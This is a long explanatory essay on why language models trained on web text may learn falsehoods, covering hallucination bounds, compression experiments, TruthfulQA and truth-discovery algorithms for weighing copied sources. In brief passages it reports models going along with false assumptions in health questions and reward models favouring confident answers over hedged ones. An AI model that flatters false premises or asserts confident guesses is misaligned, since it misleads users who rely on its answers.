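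One objection is that much of the training text consists of unreliable and contradictory opinions, so a good imitator would learn what people say, mistakes included. Defenders answer that a model can learn to tell reports from fiction and opinion by their style and layout. That works fairly well for novels, but a faulty guidebook looks just like a sound one. A perfect predictor might continue a guidebook with the date 1931 and an engineer's report with 1932. It would then have learned both dates, and the training loss would not favour the true one when a user asks a plain question. In experiments on contradictory training text, models sometimes do favour the true answer, for reasons the next section examines.

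A careful defender of the bolder reply concedes that text alone may not settle what is true. Perfect prediction guarantees only that a model has learned some structure that could have produced the text, and many possible worlds may share that structure. Our world is one of them, but the text may not be enough to identify it.

A model might improve by reflecting on what it has learned, for instance by writing out its conclusions and training on them. But if reflection led it to reject the guidebook's date, it would probably become worse at predicting the original corpus, where 1931 is the usual answer. Developers would therefore need some other measure by which the new model is better, and they cannot calculate accuracy about the world from the corpus alone. Training on pictures and video might also help, but it would do so by supplying new observations, not through reflection.

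Reflection is useful when the corpus settles a question that the model hasn't worked out. Suppose the corpus also contains a contractor's report that steel for the final span arrived in January 1932. A model that compared the report with the guidebook could infer that the bridge did not open in 1931. But it would still be relying on the report. If two different worlds could have produced the same report and guidebook, reflection could not determine which one was real. Reflection uses only the corpus, so it counts as part of the training method, and the limit of 1 still applies.

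### Facts that appear only once

Even a corpus with no false statements leaves out many facts. If it never mentions a person's birthday, it fits all 365 dates in an ordinary year equally well. The probabilities a model gives those dates add up to at most 1, so its chance of being right, averaged over the dates, is at most 1 in 365. The model could decline to answer, but a well-fitted pretrained model will often give a date anyway. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an early version of Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which links such inventions to facts mentioned only once.

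"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post saying that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody could infer this from other text. If half the posts in a large sample of this kind report a lunch that appears only once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about half of all new posts will report a lunch that is not in the sample. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often statements occur in real text, so about half of the lunches it describes must also be new. But false lunches vastly outnumber true ones, and the model cannot tell which are true, so nearly all the new lunches it describes will be false.

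Their simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$H \ge \widehat{MF} - m - \frac{300\,F}{E} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

$H$ is the share of the model's statements that are invented, $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents $n$, and $m$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. $F$ and $E$ are the numbers of true facts and possible falsehoods. If the training data is a million posts about what people ate for lunch, half of them state a fact found in no other post, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, the last two terms together subtract only 0.7 percentage points. At least 49% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements about lunch would then be invented.

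Kalai and Vempala assume an unchanging world, true training text and at most one such fact per document. Their bound gives no reason to expect a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times, or to get arithmetic wrong. They note that the title of a published paper usually appears in several places, so the invented references that models are known for need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity. The bound also does not cover copied mistakes, and nine mentions of 1931 would count as a well-documented fact even if the date were wrong.

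### Guessing and declining to answer

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because, if scaling some probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training should already have done it. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A post-trained model can therefore learn to say "I don't know" and invent birthdays less often than the bound implies.

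Tests that give no credit for declining to answer discourage models from declining, and human raters can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn to score confident answers higher.

The two-worlds argument limits how often a model can be right, but the model can still avoid being wrong by declining to answer. Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely. On an ordinary test, a guess earns 0.5 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the marking scheme proposed by Kalai and colleagues would deduct 3 points for a wrong answer. A guess would then average −1 point, so declining would be the better choice.

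*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that hallucination is unavoidable, in the sense that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. A model can still avoid false answers by declining to answer, and it has some information for deciding when to do so. The same paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can judge their own answers to some extent.

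Declining to answer helps less with popular mistakes, because a model that gives the wrong year, 1931, a probability of 90% would still answer at a threshold of 75%. To decline, it would have to account for the possibility that the nine mentions of 1931 share one source.

### People who rely on testimony

The same limit applies to people. Nobody remembers being born, so people learn their birthdays from parents and documents. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, another of Putnam's examples, and rely on experts to do so. Someone who had only the ten mentions of the bridge would be no better able than the model to tell what is true.

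People can usually get more evidence, though. Shanahan considers a man called Bob, who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If someone doubts this, Bob can go and look, consult a book, ask someone who knows the region or debate it with friends. Some of these steps could show him which of two possibilities is true when his existing information fits both. Most people never check most of what they believe, but they benefit when others check and report the results, and so does a language model trained on those reports. When the reports disagree, the model alone can't check them against the world, although a system with suitable tools sometimes can.

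People often remember who told them something and roughly when. Goldberg pointed out in January 2023 that models had no such record. A model trained on several news stories could not determine whether they described one event or several similar ones. Its training data might also include one text saying that Barack Obama is president and another saying that he no longer is, and the model could not determine which came later. This makes testimony much harder to weigh. Nine pages copied from a guidebook can look like nine separate reports, unless the text or a developer's label shows where they came from.

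### What model-written text adds

Model-written text adds statements about the world without necessarily adding observations of it. If two possible worlds, A and B, differ on some fact but produce the same corpus, they lead to the same model, which writes new pages with the same probabilities in both. When developers add those pages to the next corpus, the next model's chance of getting that fact right in A and its chance in B still add up to no more than 1.

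Pages written by a model can make a weakly supported claim look certain. Say a corpus mentions a bridge's date ten times, nine times as 1931 and once as 1932, and a model adds 90 more mentions in the same proportions. The corpus now has 90 mentions of 1931 and 10 of 1932. Suppose a reader starts out undecided between the two years and treats each mention as independent and 60% likely to be right. After the original ten mentions, this reader would put the odds on 1931 at about 26 to 1. After all hundred, the odds would be more than 100 trillion to 1, although nobody has checked the bridge or its records in the meantime. Even 26 to 1 is too high if the nine original mentions of 1931 came from one guidebook.

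Model-written text can also omit evidence that the original corpus contained. If the one writer who gave 1932 had copied it from a plaque on the bridge and said so, a careful reader could give that mention extra weight. A model might repeat the year without mentioning the plaque. If a successor were then trained only on that model's output, its training text would lack the best evidence for the correct date.

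Some model-written text can still help models get facts right. A capable model could spell out what the steel delivery implies about the opening date, and a smaller model that couldn't work this out might learn it from the text. Model-written text can also carry new information about the world if someone checks it first. Suppose a historian compares model-written pages with the archive and publishes only those with the right year. The published pages would give the year as 1931 in world A and 1932 in world B, so a model trained on them could learn which world it is in.

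## When training on contradictory text favours the true version

The two-worlds argument applies only when both worlds would produce the same text. Often they wouldn't, because a true statement usually fits with other statements, while a random mistake fits with very little. For example, a contractor's report of a late steel delivery fits with a bridge opening in 1932, but nothing else in the corpus is likely to fit with a mistyped date. Pretraining might therefore favour true statements without anyone labelling them as true.

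### The compression hypothesis

Software can use a language model's predictions to compress text. Storing a token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so lowering the pretraining loss also shortens the compressed text.

Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. The rules of mathematics produce all the correct answers. If each wrong answer is a random choice among 12 possible mistakes, recording the choices takes about 3.6 bits per problem, or 18,000 bits in total. A model with limited capacity might learn the mathematics but not the individual mistakes.

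A coherent error is a false claim or rule applied consistently, such as always expanding $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$. One short rule produces all the wrong answers, so compression does little to favour the correct ones. The hypothesis therefore predicts that training will favour truth over random errors but not over coherent ones.

### Krestnikov's experiment

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this prediction by training small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

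Krestnikov scored each model by the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are the probabilities of the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written for that problem. In the random case, there are 12 of these on average. Since the corpus contains one correct and one wrong solution per problem, a model that reproduces these frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong solutions are possible.

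| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible wrong solutions | Random errors: share against only the wrong solution in the corpus | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions had a modest advantage over random errors. Smaller models showed none, and no model favoured correct solutions over coherent errors. Scores against coherent errors fell slightly below 50%, mostly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, these scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

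The smallest models' low scores don't mean that they favoured falsehood, because they also gave some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. In a related test with no errors in the corpus, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so a small model could slightly favour the truth without its score showing it. On a second corpus, which did not pair correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and was 59.4% at 86 million.

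### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the effect

Most researchers compare the correct answer with just one wrong answer and count how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among 12 wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison, although the model is as likely to write a wrong answer as the correct one.

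By this pairwise measure, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of problems, 37 percentage points above chance. The margin is 9 points when the score includes all the possible mistakes.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper, which relied on pairwise scores. The first was that models favour truth at every size. The second was that they favour coherent errors over truth, which turned out to be an effect of length. The third was that a false system loses more probability the longer its description is. This claim rested partly on a rise in the pairwise score from 47% to 79% when two false rules, picked at random for each problem, replaced one. But the correct solutions' share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

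Krestnikov also varied the length of a single false rule, which added a number from a fixed table to the first product in a calculation. The table held between 1 and 64 numbers. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against all possible mistakes fell from 55.6% with one number to 51.3% with 64, whereas the hypothesis predicts a rise. Compression may still explain why random and coherent errors give different results, but the experiments do not measure whether it is the cause.

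The version with one number is an exception to the main finding about coherent errors. It always adds the same number, so each problem has only one possible wrong solution. Yet models of every size gave the correct solution more than half the probability, from 55.6% in the largest model to 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps the rule is harder to learn because a model must work out the correct product before adding the number, but the experiment does not test this.

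Dividing the probability among many mistakes misleads researchers who want to measure a model's preference, but it helps users. Software that always picks the most likely next token can reach the correct answer just because no single mistake is common enough to beat it. With this method, the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for the one trained on coherent errors.

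### Larger models and errors they can predict

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using problems that were not in the training text. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against coherent ones. The advantage over random errors did not grow with model size, although these models trained on less than one full pass of their data.

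In another condition, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten numbers, depending on the last digit of a number in the problem. A model could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 48% to 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the share rose above 50% again.

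This suggests that a predictable error competes better with the truth, but it does not show that the models favoured the false rule. The correct answer still held 64% to 72% of the probability when compared with the wrong answer that the rule selected. The models may simply have been less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov cannot check this because the models' parameters no longer exist.

Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Half the training text was original. In the other half, software replaced names either at random or consistently. In the consistent version, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, models of up to 86 million parameters gave the original a higher probability than the consistently altered version in only 46% to 49% of cases. The consistently altered text is about as coherent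 as the original, and nothing in the training mixture marks it as false.

With random replacements, the original won about 70% of the comparisons, but this figure means little because a model with no preference would score nearly 100% on the pairwise measure. Krestnikov could not list every possible false paragraph, since even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements. The better measure, the correct text's share of the total probability, was useless here because even an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct text just 5.6%.

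### How often and in what style a claim appears

In Krestnikov's main tests, true and false statements were equally common. The smallest model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs when coherent errors made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. Random errors did less damage. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

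How often a fact appears in the training text also affects whether a model learns it. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models got 79% to 89% of facts right when at least 1,024 sentences named both halves, but only 26% to 33% of the rarer facts.

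*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) likewise found that a model's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a subject and the answer appeared together than with how often either appeared alone. But the model also forgot some very frequent facts during training and learned some that had appeared fewer than ten times. Both studies used Wikipedia, which contains few contradictions, so they are better evidence of how models learn a fact than of how they choose between rival claims.

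Style can affect which version a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with two conflicting versions of each person's life in different styles. The model gave a higher probability to the newspaper version in 64% of tests against the novel version and 61% against the social media version. It gave a higher probability to the correctly spelled version than to the poorly spelled one in 60%.

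Li and colleagues think models learn which styles tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by adding plainly written biographies that supported either the newspapers or the novels. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the added text supported both equally, and reversed when nine-tenths of it supported the novels. So a model could learn to discount careless writing if careless writers often contradict everyone else. This would not help it discount a chatbot's false claims when they contain no spelling mistakes.

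### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Before these experiments, the best-known evidence on popular falsehoods came from *TruthfulQA* by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, and kept many of them because GPT-3 got them wrong. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person, even though "no comment" counted as truthful.

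Lin and colleagues found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a small version of GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. They called false answers like the second one imitative falsehoods, because the training text makes them likely. A larger model can imitate its training text more closely, including the superstitions it contains.

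That trend has since ended. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported that the most capable models now usually score highest. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, to be close to human performance on a new version with two choices per question. Models without post-training also appear to improve with size, but they do substantially worse than chatbots of similar ability. Much of the progress therefore probably comes from post-training, in which developers can reward true answers directly.

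Leading models have improved greatly since then, but TruthfulQA no longer measures them well. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that they have entered training data. Some models still do poorly. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one post-trained model averaged 67% truthful answers on 100 of the questions.

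A capable model can also correct a misconception and then go along with it. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that rest on false assumptions. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, scored 88% for addressing the assumptions but also 73% for going along with them.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions of the open model OLMo3 on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and on common misconceptions. The model's ability to tell them apart repeatedly rose and fell during pretraining, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. The researchers suspect that general rules and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which prevails. Any advantage that true statements have in pretraining may therefore depend partly on when training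 stops.

### Learning which authors tell the truth

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model groups authors by shared features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If some groups are usually truthful, the model can learn to imitate a truthful kind of author, which the paper calls a persona. The model could then answer correctly on a subject where most of its training text is wrong.

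Researchers trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not help. The model had apparently learned a general way of answering, not just new facts.

However, part of what the model learned may have been style. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) found that TruthfulQA's true answers are longer and more hedged than its false ones, and that a simple classifier can partly separate them using those differences. When Joshi and colleagues used a different set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error.

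Their second experiment gives clearer support. Several artificial authors wrote equations using operators that each had a true and a false meaning. When some authors were reliable about every operator and others about none, a model could predict, after seeing a new author use three operators, whether that author would use the fourth correctly. It could not do this consistently when each author was right about different operators. However, the researchers labelled every equation with its author and assumed that true and false answers were equally easy to calculate.

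Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why such learning lowers the pretraining loss. If false statements tend to appear together, recognising one helps a model predict the next. In their simplest setting, this lowers the loss by up to one bit per later answer. In news articles, they found that two events labelled "certain-false" occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence that mistakes appear together, because the label normally means that an article presents an event as not having happened, not that the article is wrong. In their small artificial model, "true" means the most frequent answer in training.

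Personas and style cannot explain Krestnikov's 59%, since the correct and wrong solutions had the same format and no named authors. In ordinary text, though, both could add to any effect of compression. They help only if mistakes come with some recognisable sign of an unreliable author, and a chatbot usually writes its true and false statements in the same voice.

### Scattered and repeated mistakes

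If the wrong years given for a bridge all differ, the correct year can stand out just by being the most common, even if the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov's results suggest that truth may also have a modest advantage over errors that a model cannot predict, but not over most coherent errors.

People who independently get the year of an event wrong will often give different years. A popular chatbot could give thousands of users the same wrong year, and they could publish it on thousands of pages. Training may therefore average out scattered human mistakes but preserve one that models repeat consistently.

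That conclusion is an inference, and the comparison is imperfect, because Krestnikov's errors came from simple programs rather than language models. A model that learns a coherent but false mathematical rule can use it to work out the wrong answer to a new problem, but it can't work out one bridge's opening year from a wrong year for another. It would learn the wrong year because that year appears often in the training text. The danger also depends on how often different chatbots make the same mistake.

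A direct test would start with questions that have a known answer and only a few possible wrong ones, such as which decade a bridge opened in. Having few possible wrong answers would avoid the problem that spoiled part of the Wikipedia test. Researchers would collect real mistakes from people working independently, from one language model asked many times, and from several different models. They would train otherwise identical models from scratch on three corpora, one for each source of mistakes. In every corpus, half the statements about each question would be true, and all statements would have the same style and length.

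The researchers would measure the correct answer's share against all the wrong answers combined, and also record which answer each model ranked first. If the inference is right, the correct answer's share should be close to 50% after training on the single model's mistakes and higher after training on the people's. If the two shares are equal but the people's mistakes lead to more correct first choices, the benefit comes only from dividing the errors among many answers.

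## Estimating which sources to trust when they disagree

Pretraining does not score sources for reliability, so the nine pages with the wrong year for the bridge outweigh the one with the right year, even if that page belongs to a site that is nearly always right. A developer who knew which sites were reliable could give their pages more weight in the corpus, and a retrieval system could fetch those pages first. Truth discovery is a family of algorithms that jointly estimate which sources are reliable and which claims are true, using little more than a table of who claims what.

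### From equal trust to weighted votes

A reliable source is one that makes true claims, but often the best evidence for a claim is that reliable sources make it. To deal with this circularity, truth discovery software first assumes that every source has the same accuracy, say 80%, and uses that figure to calculate the probability of each claim. It then re-estimates each source's accuracy as the average probability of the claims that the source makes. It repeats both steps with the new accuracies until the estimates barely change.

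The approach goes back to work on medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied observers who make mistakes when recording facts about a patient, in cases where nobody knows the right entry. They estimated each observer's error rates with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the right entries and estimating the error rates. They described the algorithm as "slow but sure".

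TruthFinder, which Yin and others published in 2008, applied a similar idea to websites. In its basic form, a claim's probability is the chance that at least one of its sources is right. If three sites that are each 80% accurate give 1931, that year gets a probability of 99.2%. If two other sites with the same accuracy give 1932, that year gets 96%, although the bridge can't have opened in both years. TruthFinder reduces this overconfidence with a fixed correction.

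Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, made the possible answers compete instead. They assumed that each question has one true answer and $n$ false ones. A source with accuracy $A$ gives the true answer with probability $A$ and any particular false answer with probability $(1-A)/n$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is the weight of the source's vote:

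$$\text{vote} = \ln\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

The answer with the highest total vote wins. With ten possible false answers, a source that is right 95% of the time has a vote of 5.2, nearly as much as two sources that are right 60% of the time, which have votes of 2.7 each. A source that picks at random among the eleven answers has a vote of zero.

### Three copies against two observations

Suppose five sites give a bridge's opening year. Three give 1931, which is wrong, and two give 1932, which is right. Each site is right 80% of the time, and there are ten equally likely false years, so each site multiplies the odds on its year by 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. If all five found the year independently, the odds are 40³ to 40², or 40 to 1, in favor of 1931. If the three sites copied one guidebook, they count as one source, and the odds are 40² to 40, or 40 to 1, in favor of 1932.

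Copying is often partial, because a site may check some of what it takes. Dong and colleagues therefore include a probability $c$ that a copier took a given answer from the original. If $c$ is 0.8 and two of the three sites are known copiers of the third, each copier counts as a fifth of a vote. The error then has 1.4 votes and the truth has 2, so the odds on the truth are about 9 to 1.

Usually nobody knows for certain who copied whom. If the other two sites are independent, the correct year in this example moves ahead once the software estimates that the chance of copying between each pair of the three sites is more than about 48%.

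False reports have long spread this way on the web. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two accurate sites will agree on most questions even if neither has seen the other, because each question has only one true answer. Agreement on the same mistake is much rarer, since there are many mistakes to choose from. Source dependence, in which one source copies another or both copy a third, therefore shows most clearly in shared errors. In the 2009 paper, the odds that two sources are dependent are

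$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(1-c+\frac{c}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(1-c+\frac{cn}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial probability of dependence and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. The two sources share $k_t$ true answers and $k_f$ false ones, and disagree on $k_d$ questions. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, $c$ = 0.8 and $n$ = 10, each shared true answer multiplies the odds of dependence by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 40, and each disagreement divides them by 5. One shared false answer therefore raises the odds about as much as 20 shared true ones, and raises an initial probability of 20% to 91%.

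That figure assumes that every false answer is equally likely, which is often untrue. Two sites may both repeat a popular misconception, or both still list a retired politician. Dong and colleagues offer an extension that gives less weight to a false answer if many sources share it.

The researchers tested the method on data from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. The data covered 1,263 computer science titles, and they checked who wrote 100 of them by looking at the names on the covers.

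| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 71% |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar answers | 89% |

Being copied often was not a sign of quality. A majority vote among only the ten most copied shops got 58% right. In a simulation with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without discounting copies did worse than a simple majority, because the copiers made one another look accurate.

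With 100 books, the last two rows of the table differ by just two books. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), which compares twelve truth discovery methods, reports that judging them against a small set of known answers can bias the comparison.

Sources must also make claims about the same things before anyone can compare them. Of roughly 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Web pages about an obscure bridge may share only one or two claims.

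### When a model rewrites the copy

If sites have few claims in common, software can look for shared wording instead. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used a text-similarity detector to link about one in five sampled news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. When the language model phi4 judged which claims to accept, three reprints of a report about an unknown person raised its acceptance of false claims from 21% to 90%. In a simulation of a system that keeps learning from the news, removing copies before the judging step reduced the number of lies accepted from a network of copying sites.

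This defence works only if the detector recognises the copies, and rewrites by phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash all got past it. A different test, checking whether a report names anything new, caught most of these rewrites and reduced the share of reworded lies that the judge accepted from 67% to 20%. When the rewriting model invented extra details, the share fell only to 40%. The test also caught only 17% of real articles that shared a source with another article. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* recommends also checking credits, ownership and timing, as a journalist would.

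Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's method compares sites' answers, so it could still detect copying if a site reworded another's text but kept ten of its mistakes. But the two sites would need to have many claims in common, and the method would have to identify which claims were mistakes.

Separate language models can also make the same mistakes as if one had copied the other, even if neither had access to the other's output. If two developers train on the same faulty guidebook, both models may repeat its error and answer 1931. Algorithms that descend from Dawid and Skene's usually assume that sources make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when models share errors. The paper used models' internal numbers to estimate whether each model treated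 a claim as true. The errors had a correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

Anyone can measure this overlap by asking two chatbots the same thousand questions with known answers. Correcting for it is harder on the web, where hundreds of sites may each publish a few answers from one chatbot without saying so. Each site then looks like a separate source, with too few answers to compare with those on other sites.

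### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

The largest published test of these ideas predates modern chatbots. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) estimated the accuracy of websites from the facts on them, using 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from more than 2 billion pages. Each fact was a triple, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

The extraction software made far more mistakes than the pages did, so a simple vote could count Google's own errors against a website. The paper's main example has eight pages and five extraction programs. Four pages say that Obama is American, two say Kenyan, and two don't mention a nationality. The programs misread some pages and produce "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times.

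To break such ties, the researchers estimated separately whether a page really makes a claim and whether the claim is true. Programs that usually agree with the others get more weight in deciding what a page says. In the example, this recovers the real contents of all eight pages. The software then applies the same vote as in the 2009 paper. At an accuracy of 60% and with ten possible false answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15, so four pages against two give odds of 225 to 1 for "USA".

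The researchers could score the roughly 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites that had at least five facts the software had probably extracted correctly. They checked 100 random sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the sampled facts were trivial, off the site's main topic or wrongly extracted, and no site failed for stating too many falsehoods.

The accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. A developer who selects training text by popularity could therefore include a lot of gossip and miss many small, accurate sites.

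The method scored only 119 million pages, about 6% of the pages in the data. Extraction is probably easier now, because a language model can read a page and list its claims, as GPT-4o-mini did in Dolezal and colleagues' study of new websites.

The researchers treated websites as independent even though they knew that some take their data from others. A site that copied a popular mistake could therefore raise both the mistake's probability and its own score. Checking every pair of the 5.6 million sites for copying would take nearly 16 trillion comparisons, and the researchers wrote that copy detection needed more work before it could handle data on that scale.

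### What the sources must be like

Truth discovery works without labelled answers because it makes assumptions about the sources. In the basic 2009 model, an independent source must be more likely to give the true answer than any one false answer. If there are ten false answers and mistakes are spread evenly among them, a source needs to be right only slightly more than 9% of the time. With enough such sources, the true answer gets the most votes. If the mistakes all fall on one answer, as they might when many people ask the same chatbot, the sources must be right more than half the time.

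On yes-or-no questions, the algorithm cannot test this assumption. A world in which most sources are right 80% of the time would produce exactly the same table of claims as one in which every true answer is reversed and those same sources are right 20% of the time. The software returns the first world only because it starts every source at 80% accuracy. Repeating the calculation doesn't resolve this ambiguity, which is the same one described in the two-worlds argument.

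The same five sites can illustrate how a false majority forms. Suppose they now cover ten bridges. Three sites copied a guidebook that has four of the years wrong, while the other two sent someone to read the plaques and got all ten right. All five sites agree on the six bridges that the guidebook has right. The software has no information about the copying.

| | Real accuracy | First estimate | After one round | After two rounds |
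|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sites that copied | 60% | 80% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Two sites that checked | 100% | 80% | 61% | 60% |

For each disputed bridge, the odds in favor of the wrong year start at 40 to 1. After one round of re-estimating the sources, they rise to about 4 million to 1. Because the three copying sites agree with one another, their estimated accuracy becomes almost perfect, which makes their shared mistakes look more likely to be true.

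Testing for copying at this point would make matters worse. The software now treats the four correct years as false, and the two careful sites share all four. With the settings used above, the formula puts the odds that these two sites are dependent at nearly 2 million to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 for any pair of the real copiers. For this reason, Dong and colleagues warn that the software must consider copying from the first round. Even that may not be enough here, because the two careful sites agree on every bridge and so look as dependent as the copiers. They would be easier to distinguish from copiers if they occasionally disagreed, as independent observers do.

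The researchers also tested whether false sources could fool their method. They simulated 25 honest sources, five of them independent, and added sources that all gave the same false answer to one question. When the added sources copied all their other answers from one source, even 1,000 of them could not change the result. But four were enough if they copied 80% of their other answers from a source that answered every other question correctly and filled in the rest at random. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 added sources. The method therefore resists sources that are often wrong together, but is poor at catching an isolated mistake from sources that are usually right, which may well include sites that publish answers from a good chatbot.

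Another assumption is that each question has a single true answer. That suits a date of birth, but a person can have several children, and a new bridge may have one opening for pedestrians and another for cars. Facts that change cause a similar problem, because the 2009 method uses a snapshot of claims about things that don't change. If a developer applied it to election news, it would lower the score of the first site to report that Steny Hoyer was retiring, because that site would contradict all the others.

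Finally, at least some sources must be based on observation of the world, because no algorithm can find the right year if all five sites copied the guidebook.

### Anchoring the scores

Outside information can show which side of a disagreement is right. *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)* (Pasternack and Roth, 2010) showed how to add known facts and common-sense rules to any algorithm of this type. One rule for the bridge might be that it could not open before its steel arrived.

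Google's researchers set the starting scores from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of giving every source the same score. This roughly halved the average squared error of their probabilities for the facts, from 0.105 to 0.054. Part of the gain may be circular, because Freebase also provided many of the answers used to grade the results. If Freebase had one value for a fact, the researchers counted any other value as false, so a page with correct, newer information could be marked wrong.

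Recent versions apply the idea to retrieval, to choose among a handful of fetched documents. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, score each source and then take a weighted vote among the answers the sources support.

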